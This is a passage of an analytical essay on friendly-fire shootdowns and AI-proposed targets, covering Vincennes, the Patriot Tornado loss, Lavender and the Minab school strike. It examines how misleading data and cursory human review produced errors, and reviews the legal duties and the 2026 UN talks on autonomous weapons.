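The Vincennes's displays made it harder to catch the mistaken reports that the aircraft was descending. The ship's four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but they could not show altitude in real time. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select its track, read a number on a small console display, remember it and compare it with a later one. The captain's adviser had such a display in front of him but passed on the reports without looking at it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

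Fogarty offered two explanations for the false reports. First, the petty officer may have called out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and either he or his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude. The second explanation, which came from Navy medical staff, was "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may unconsciously reject or distort readings that don't fit an attack.

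Some of the testimony about a descent was probably based on false memories. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the Airbus reached about 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty's list of recorded radio and voice circuits does not include the internal circuit, so the timing of the spoken reports depends largely on what people remembered.

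A reused track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first called the Airbus track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides had used to report it. Three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes briefly selected the track of that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. The Airbus never exceeded about 385 knots before the missile hit, but two crew members remembered its speed as 445 and 450 knots. Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the data link, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence. But his team could not recover what the captain and his two senior officers had selected on their displays.

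### Evidence that fitted an airliner equally well

Apart from the two false reports, most of the captain's evidence was accurate, but an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would also have produced nearly all of it.

| Evidence for an attack | Was it true? | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft came from an airfield with fighters | Yes | Ten civilian flights were due to leave the same airport that day |
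| It flew towards the ship | Yes | The fighting had brought the ship within a mile of the centre of the airliner's route |
| It flew lower than most airliners | Yes | It was still climbing after take-off |
| It was off the centre of the route | Yes, by 3.4 nautical miles | The route extended 10 miles to each side, but the screen showed only a line |
| It gave off no detectable radar signals | Yes | Its angle of climb made its weather radar hard to detect, if the radar was on |
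| It did not answer warnings | Yes | The pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency |

Each of these cues was only slightly more likely to come from a fighter than from an airliner. Even all six together would have done little to distinguish the two, though a long list of suspicious facts can easily feel conclusive.

The airliner's silence was especially weak evidence. Half the warnings went out on a military frequency that, according to the Navy's briefing for arriving ships, commercial aircraft would not answer. The others went out on the civilian distress frequency while the pilot was busy talking to air traffic control. These gave a course, speed and altitude, but Fogarty considered them ambiguous because a pilot could not tell which aircraft the ship was addressing. American ships had only one radio for the civilian band, and retuning it could take an hour, so the crew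 could not easily listen to the airport. The crew also had little experience to judge by, since only 2 of the 150 challenges US ships issued in the previous month were to commercial aircraft.

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain decided it was not a threat. The comparison is a little unfair to Vincennes because the aircraft was not flying towards Sides. Still, the two crew members' judgement might have helped Vincennes if it had reached the ship, but the officer directing the frigate's defence did not recall hearing it.

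The senior officers disagreed about whether correct information would have changed the outcome. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the remaining nine miles. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer's data, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty and Crist have the better argument. The captain had already held fire at 20 miles because he had no electronic evidence of a fighter, so he was evidently still open to doubt.

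Fogarty nevertheless found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and the US Department of Defense directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. The recommendations dealt mostly with design and training. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF unit follow the selected track automatically. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending", the only one of these changes that would have meant the crew didn't have to compare successive altitudes from memory.

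### The Tornado that matched a missile profile

The Patriot battery had the opposite problem. Its crew relayed the computer's information correctly, but the information was wrong.

Late on 22 March 2003 GMT, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) heading straight for the battery. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how this happened.

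The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the absence of an IFF reply. The designers had based the criteria on the many types of these missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry concluded that much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better.

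The crew checked the label by challenging the track by IFF, and received no answer. The computer had already taken the lack of a reply into account when it assigned the label, so the check added almost no information. If the transponder was broken, a second challenge would fail for the same reason as the first.

The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. The system had passed a ground check before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they had known about the fault.

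The battery's own IFF protection was also incomplete. Its equipment for the encrypted Mode 4 worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Mode 1 would have helped if the aircraft's fault affected only Mode 4, but a power failure could have disabled both modes.

A wider view of the airspace might have saved the Tornado, because its position and route could have identified it even without IFF. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link of their own and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The planners who set the aircraft's return route had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

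The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says that they were watching up to 50 tracks and that the battery had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. An Australian Army article in The Cove says that the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the computer classified it. The longer figure may include the time before the crew took up the track and the interceptor's flight time, but this is not clear from the published accounts.

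According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have changed the label if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The label therefore created much of the time pressure that discouraged them from questioning it. Aboard Gettysburg, the belief that the target was a cruise missile had the same effect.

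### More than 4,000 friendly flights per missile

The Register (2004) reported that another Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. One crew member's mistake on a single night cannot explain all three incidents.

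The number of friendly aircraft partly explains the Patriot shootdowns. Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News, while coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile shot down. With so few real targets, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false.

The table assumes that the computer recognises all nine missiles and also labels a small fraction of friendly flights as missiles.

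| Friendly flights labelled as missiles | Number of false labels | Share of all "missile" labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The actual results were close to the middle row. Two aircraft lost in about 40,000 flights is a low error rate, one in 20,000. But if Patriot destroyed nine missiles and two friendly jets, 18% of the targets it destroyed were friendly. A crew needs to know that share when it decides whether to trust a label, and it can't be calculated from a test that reports only how often the system recognises missiles and aircraft correctly.

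For the same reason, a missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is a missile. If 5% of friendly flights fail to reply, as in the earlier examples, then 2,000 of the 40,000 flights are silent. Even if all nine missiles are silent too, fewer than one silent object in 200 is a missile. A single flight may also pass several batteries, each of which could mislabel it.

The odds that the computer's identification was correct were probably even lower for the Tornado. The nine missiles were ballistic, but the computer had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British summary does not mention any real anti-radiation missile attack on the battery. If Iraq fired no such missiles during the campaign, every anti-radiation identification was false, however rarely the computer made one.

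These averages can also mislead, because missiles come in bursts. In the minute after a launch warning, a missile is far more likely than the campaign average suggests. A Patriot crew therefore needs current warnings from outside its battery, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had poor access to them.

### Hawley's argument about training

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career studying Patriot for the US Army, argues that its crews were not prepared to supervise it. They got brief training, much of it in drills, and then spent long periods watching a system that operated mostly on its own, which he says left them unable to judge when to intervene. An operator who never identifies aircraft without the computer gets little practice at it, and long stretches without an attack make it hard to stay alert.

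The British inquiry supports his point about training. It describes the crew as fully trained, but says their training focused on general threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. FlightGlobal calls the operators newly trained. Both descriptions can be true if a person can complete the course without learning when the computer is likely to be wrong.

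There is less evidence that long monitoring contributed to the Tornado's loss. The crew noticed the track, challenged it and followed the rules, so inattention does not explain the shot. A fully alert crew with the same training and communications would probably have fired too. Months of watching a mostly correct system may still have taught the operators not to question it, but the British summary does not examine this.

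The Vincennes crew was under intense pressure, had the Navy's highest readiness ratings and did far more than monitor a computer. This greater human involvement did not produce better judgement, because crew members replaced correct readings with false ones. Despite the high ratings, the crew's training had a gap like the Patriot crew's. In one exercise on the way to the Gulf, they distinguished friends from enemies mainly by encrypted IFF, which cannot identify an airliner. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises follow commercial flight profiles.

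Exercises can also mislead crews about how often alarms are real. If nine in ten alarms in a drill are real, the crew learns to fire quickly and is usually right, but it may then deploy where most alarms are false. More hours of the same drill would strengthen the habit, so an instructor would have to include many friendly aircraft and a fair number of wrong labels.

### Automatic fire against missiles

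The case for automatic operation is strongest against ballistic missiles. A missile falling at 1,500 metres a second covers 25 kilometres in 17 seconds, and several may arrive together. A crew that had to examine each one could easily run out of time to intercept it. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended.

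An aircraft gives the crew more time than a ballistic missile does. At 250 metres a second, it takes 100 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, the distance at which the Patriot battery destroyed the Tornado. The speed of ballistic missiles therefore does not justify automatic fire at everything. An army could let the computer fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require a person to confirm the identity of anything slower. However, if the computer mistook an aircraft for a ballistic missile, it would still fire without that confirmation.

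Anti-radiation missiles are the difficult case because they threaten the crew itself and leave little time to check the system's identification. Instead of firing, the crew may be able to switch off the radar, which can make such a missile lose its target. This would temporarily leave nearby troops without protection from ballistic missiles, and it may not work against missiles that store the radar's location. But if the system's identification is far more likely to be false than true, a short gap in coverage may be better than firing immediately.

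The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and, as SpaceNews reported, found that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised combat identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These findings are linked, because a crew with more authority but no better information can only repeat a failed IFF challenge, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

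### Changes after 2003

The British made the most specific changes. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF challenge to every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The check after take-off is more robust than the warning because it tests the whole exchange and does not depend on the aircraft detecting its own fault, though it would miss a failure later in the flight.

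It is less clear how much Patriot has improved. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as finding that the problem behind the shootdowns was "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. The US Army has continued to revise the software, and DOT&E describes tests of one new version between May 2012 and January 2013. The revisions could have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles, but the existence of a new version is not evidence that they did.

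To measure progress, testers would have to run the software against thousands of simulated friendly flights, some with failed transponders, and count how many it labelled as missiles. If the software mislabelled one friendly flight in 20,000, a test with only 1,000 would have a 95% chance of finding no false labels. Testers would also have to give crews the same simulated traffic and count how many false labels they rejected.

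## Human review of AI-selected targets and the rules that govern it

Armies also use software to propose targets on the ground, such as buildings or people, which a human reviewer then approves or rejects. This may happen hours or weeks before anyone fires, so the reviewer often has more time than a Patriot crew, but can make the same mistake. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the photograph or database entry that the program used is repeating an observation already made, as the Patriot crew did when it challenged the Tornado by IFF. The check can reveal errors in how the program processed the information, but not what is missing from the photograph or entry.

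### How a program proposes a target

A program learns to find targets in images from pictures in which people have marked objects such as tanks or missile launchers. It then searches new satellite or drone pictures for areas that resemble these examples and gives each a score. The reviewer typically sees the picture with an outline round the object, a label and perhaps the score. The reviewer may notice that an object labelled as a launcher is a fuel lorry, but can't tell from the picture if a real launcher drove away an hour after it was taken and a bus now stands there.

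Appearance helps less with buildings. A two-storey block could be a barracks or a school, and whether it is a lawful target depends mostly on who uses it. That information usually comes from a database, and an analyst may have entered it years earlier.

Programs that propose people as targets work from personal data. Such a program might learn from the phone contacts and movements of people whom intelligence officers already consider fighters, then score everyone else by how closely their records match. The army chooses the score above which it treats someone as a suspect. Most people aren't fighters, so even a small error rate among non-fighters produces many wrong names, as with Patriot's false alarms. Suppose a program screens a million people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. If it finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly marks 1% of everyone else, 35% of the names on its list are wrong. To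 reduce that share to 10% while still finding 90% of the fighters, it could wrongly mark only about one non-fighter in 490.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described a system called Lavender, which the Israeli military had reportedly used to identify people in Gaza for assassination. Fortune (2024) gave an early account of their investigation. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites press reports that the program identified 37,000 potential targets.

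According to claims carried by Longreads (2024), officers had general approval early in the war to use Lavender's lists. They did not have to check thoroughly why the program had chosen a person or examine the raw intelligence. One anonymous source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army reportedly knew when it allowed this that about 10% of the marks were errors, and that some of the people marked had only a loose connection to a militant group.

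Checking that a target is male removes few errors. Suppose 10 of 100 marked people are not fighters, and 3 of those 10 are women. Rejecting the women leaves 7 wrong names among 97, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 7%. An officer who approves every man on the list contributes almost nothing to the decision, by Douer and Meyer's proposed measure of responsibility.

An officer who read the raw intelligence would have caught some of the remaining errors, such as the selection of a man whose only link to a militant group was a cousin's phone number. The officer would probably have missed that a phone had changed hands, because the records would still attribute the new owner's calls to the previous owner. Finding that error would require a source outside the phone records, such as a recent sighting of the person carrying the phone.

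The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed, but it disputes much of this account. It said that the computer's data were only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that it reviewed targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage.

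The first part of the reply is consistent with the investigation, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision, and the data were formally advisory. However, the denial that AI identified terrorists contradicts the investigation. The investigation drew on six intelligence officials, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one person describing their own practice. The length of each review and the share of names that officers rejected would show how much the officers' reviews contributed, but the military has published neither.

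Longer reviews would have been possible, at least in principle. A staff of 100 could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in about nine weeks. That is a heavy burden in wartime, but the war lasted much longer.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began as a program for finding objects in drone footage and now combines more than 150 data inputs on a digital map. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In a memo of 9 March, the Pentagon ordered that it become a program of record, with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

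Maven's map outlines potential targets in one colour and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in another. This helps reviewers, but the map can show a school only if the underlying data include it. A reviewer may take a missing school symbol as evidence that no school is there, much as a crew takes a missing IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll higher, at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The school had once belonged to an adjoining naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

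People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it found US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error in the target list. Later investigations by Bloomberg and CNN show how much evidence existed; the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises the first, and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises the second.

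| Evidence about the site | What it indicated | Why it did not prevent the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Main targeting database | A Revolutionary Guard facility | Nobody had updated the entry |
| Warnings on old target records | The records needed review | Senior commanders reportedly approved some of these targets anyway, to save time |
| An analyst's note from 2019 | The site had changed | The note was in a separate system |
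| Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 | Bright paint, a football field and markings for children | Planners reportedly used a picture that did not show the school |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Could have identified civilians nearby | None of them reviewed the site |

The analyst's note was an omitted cue for anyone who worked only from the main database. The warnings about old records were a form of sensor status, so if CNN's sources are right, at least part of the gap in the evidence was visible and commanders accepted the risk.

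The planners' satellite picture was reportedly about seven years old, which would date it to around 2019, but commercial pictures already showed the football field by 2018. The planners' picture may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised a school. An old picture that looks normal can reassure a reviewer more than having no picture.

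Maven's role in the mistake is disputed. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Both accounts can be true, since the software may have worked as the contract specified while its users relied on a check it didn't perform.

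Old data also caused mistaken strikes before anyone used machine learning to find targets. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at an earlier address. Targeting was faster in 2026. Assessing a proposed target list could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

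The age of a record matters more on a list that long. If one military building in 500 passes into civilian use each year, a record checked a year ago has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and one last checked ten years ago has a chance of about 2%. A list of 1,000 buildings would then include about 2 civilian sites if every record were a year old, and about 20 if every record were ten years old.

The Pentagon had also lost many of the people who might have noticed. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 staff once worked on preventing civilian harm and that the administration cut roughly 90% of that effort. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though it later refilled some posts.

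After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. This is a sensible use of automation, because a program can compare the dates on 1,000 records without fatigue affecting the results. But a count of anomalies doesn't show how many wrong records the function misses. The function also can't find a contradiction if all its sources repeat the same old entry.

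The Pentagon had not released its full report by mid-October 2026, and senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The claims about Maven therefore rest on anonymous officials. The finding about outdated data is better supported because several news organisations confirmed it separately, but the public has only their accounts of it.

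### Language models as targeting aids

In late 2024 Maven gained access to Anthropic's Claude, a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and write. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and produce new targets.

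A model that ranks targets from database records carries over the errors in those records. It might put an old entry near the top of a list and add a fluent explanation that gives the reviewer no new evidence about the site. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to 3DTested. That dispute concerned weapons that act without human approval, not the quality of the data people use to approve a strike.

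Published tests with real users are scarce. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline tool for the Brazilian Air Force to help analysts identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance pictures. It searches the official manual for the 20 most relevant passages, narrows them to at most 5 and gives these to a language model, which answers with references to the manual. Analysts can easily look up the cited passages to check whether its answer matches the doctrine.

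The researchers gave four Brazilian image analysts and the tool the same ten multiple-choice questions on antennas and electromagnetic waves. Three analysts answered all ten correctly, while the fourth analyst and the tool each got eight right. When the tool gave only its answers, it took 7.1 minutes, compared with the analysts' average of 26.5. When it also justified each answer, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst took.

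Ten questions are too few to measure accuracy, because a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The questions also tested background knowledge, not the ability to identify equipment in a picture. Most importantly, none of the analysts used the tool. They wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests that they would welcome help, but the trial of analysts using the tool has not yet been run. That trial would benefit from including pictures where the equipment has moved or the manual is out of date, since the manual cannot help with either.

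### The duties to verify and to presume

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains the most detailed legal rules. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

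Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is not contributing to military action.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The treaty therefore does not bind the countries that used Maven and Lavender. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law, still binds both countries, and both accept that it requires feasible precautions. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The Pentagon long denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained one, but in a July 2023 revision it told commanders to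 presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives.

These articles apply only partly to the air-defence cases because they cover attacks that may affect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, and this is the relevant duty when a ship's target may be an airliner. The rules also protect civilians, not the attacker's own forces, so the shots at the Super Hornets and the Tornado raise different legal questions.

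The protocol gives no percentage for "doubt". When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that it understood the rule in Article 50 to apply only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. It is debatable whether a 10% error rate amounts to substantial doubt. A commander could argue that every wartime identification is uncertain, and that an average for a whole list gives no reason to doubt any particular name. But until someone checks a name, the average is the best estimate of the chance that it is wrong. An officer who knows the rate and doesn't look at the underlying intelligence has a weak claim to have done everything feasible.

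### What is feasible when nobody knows that data are missing

States often interpret "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. This standard protects people who act on the information they have. If a record looks complete and the picture agrees with it, the operator may see no reason to check again. The presumptions about civilian status don't help either, because they apply only once someone is in doubt, and an old entry marked "naval base" doesn't cause doubt by itself.

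The duty to verify also falls on the people who plan an attack. They can know that old records are often wrong without knowing which ones. They can set a maximum age for records, connect analysts' notes to the target database and require a recent picture. If those precautions are practicable, an operator's ignorance of a particular gap doesn't excuse the failure to take them.

On this reading, what counts as "available" depends partly on how an army organises its information. The United States had the analyst's note from 2019, but the planners did not see it. The same question arose over the captain of USS Gettysburg, but the planners in Minab had years to link the note to the record, which makes it harder to call the information unavailable.

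The United States also had more control over timing than an air-defence crew has, because its commanders chose when to begin the air campaign. Twenty analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a little over one eight-hour shift. Hitting many targets at once can destroy missiles before the enemy launches them, but this reason for speed is weakest for a fixed building, because commanders could have waited for a new photograph before striking it.

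Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the US military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions in Minab. Just Security, a legal publication, traces the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's old classification of the building. In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House said the Human Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights.

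The published evidence supports Human Rights Watch's conclusion about precautions if the accounts of the warnings are accurate. Without the warnings, the case against the commanders who approved the strike would be weaker, but there would still be a case against those who maintained the database and designed the review.

### Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 version also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. 3DTested still described that version as current in March 2026.

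The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as those that protect ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, are exempt from the senior review. That exemption is consistent with the argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles.

Another provision, more relevant to missing data, requires displays that trained operators can understand and that give feedback on the system's status. A sensor-status indicator would provide such feedback. But the directive sets no minimum standard for the evidence behind a label, such as requiring a second source or limiting the age of a record.

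It also has little bearing on the kind of mistake made in Minab. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile sent to coordinates a commander has approved does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if a program proposed the target and the commander hardly looked at it.

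### The 2026 UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. In December 2025, their group of experts (CCW GGE on LAWS) was working from a draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group revised the draft and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

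The group's chairman summarised the report's elements for a possible agreement at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include human judgement and control sufficient to comply with the law of armed conflict, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and rules on responsibility. Another element is that users must be able to understand how a weapon will work and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This could matter for missing data if it came to cover sensor failure.

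Despite the consensus, there is some disagreement about what the words require. According to a separate United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through important deletions at the last minute.

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*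 (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text. The ICRC pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons while the law has not changed. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings for which nobody is accountable. Austria fears that without a treaty, each country will interpret existing law in its own way. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In a working paper, ICRC (2026)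 also proposes restricting the targets of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks or radars, which are military no matter who uses them.

This last proposal suits what programs can recognise. A sensor can identify a tank by its shape, but it can't determine from a house's shape whether a militia uses the building. The restriction wouldn't protect a civilian site that a database wrongly lists as a military base, so it would also need a duty to check the listing.

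Russia replied at the preparatory meeting that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It claimed, without giving figures, that the weapons can greatly reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent. The general idea that automated identification can reduce error has some support. Software could have compared the age of every record on the Iran target list with the date of the latest picture. The earlier shootdowns are mixed evidence, since the crew made the error aboard USS Vincennes and the computer made it in the Tornado case.

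If automation reduces error, that is a good reason to use it for checking targets, but a weak argument against binding rules. A treaty could require armies to verify targets from a separate and recent source and let software do part of the work. A rule that required only human approval, which the strike on the school in Minab had, would be easier to agree on, but it would also be easier to satisfy without improving anything.
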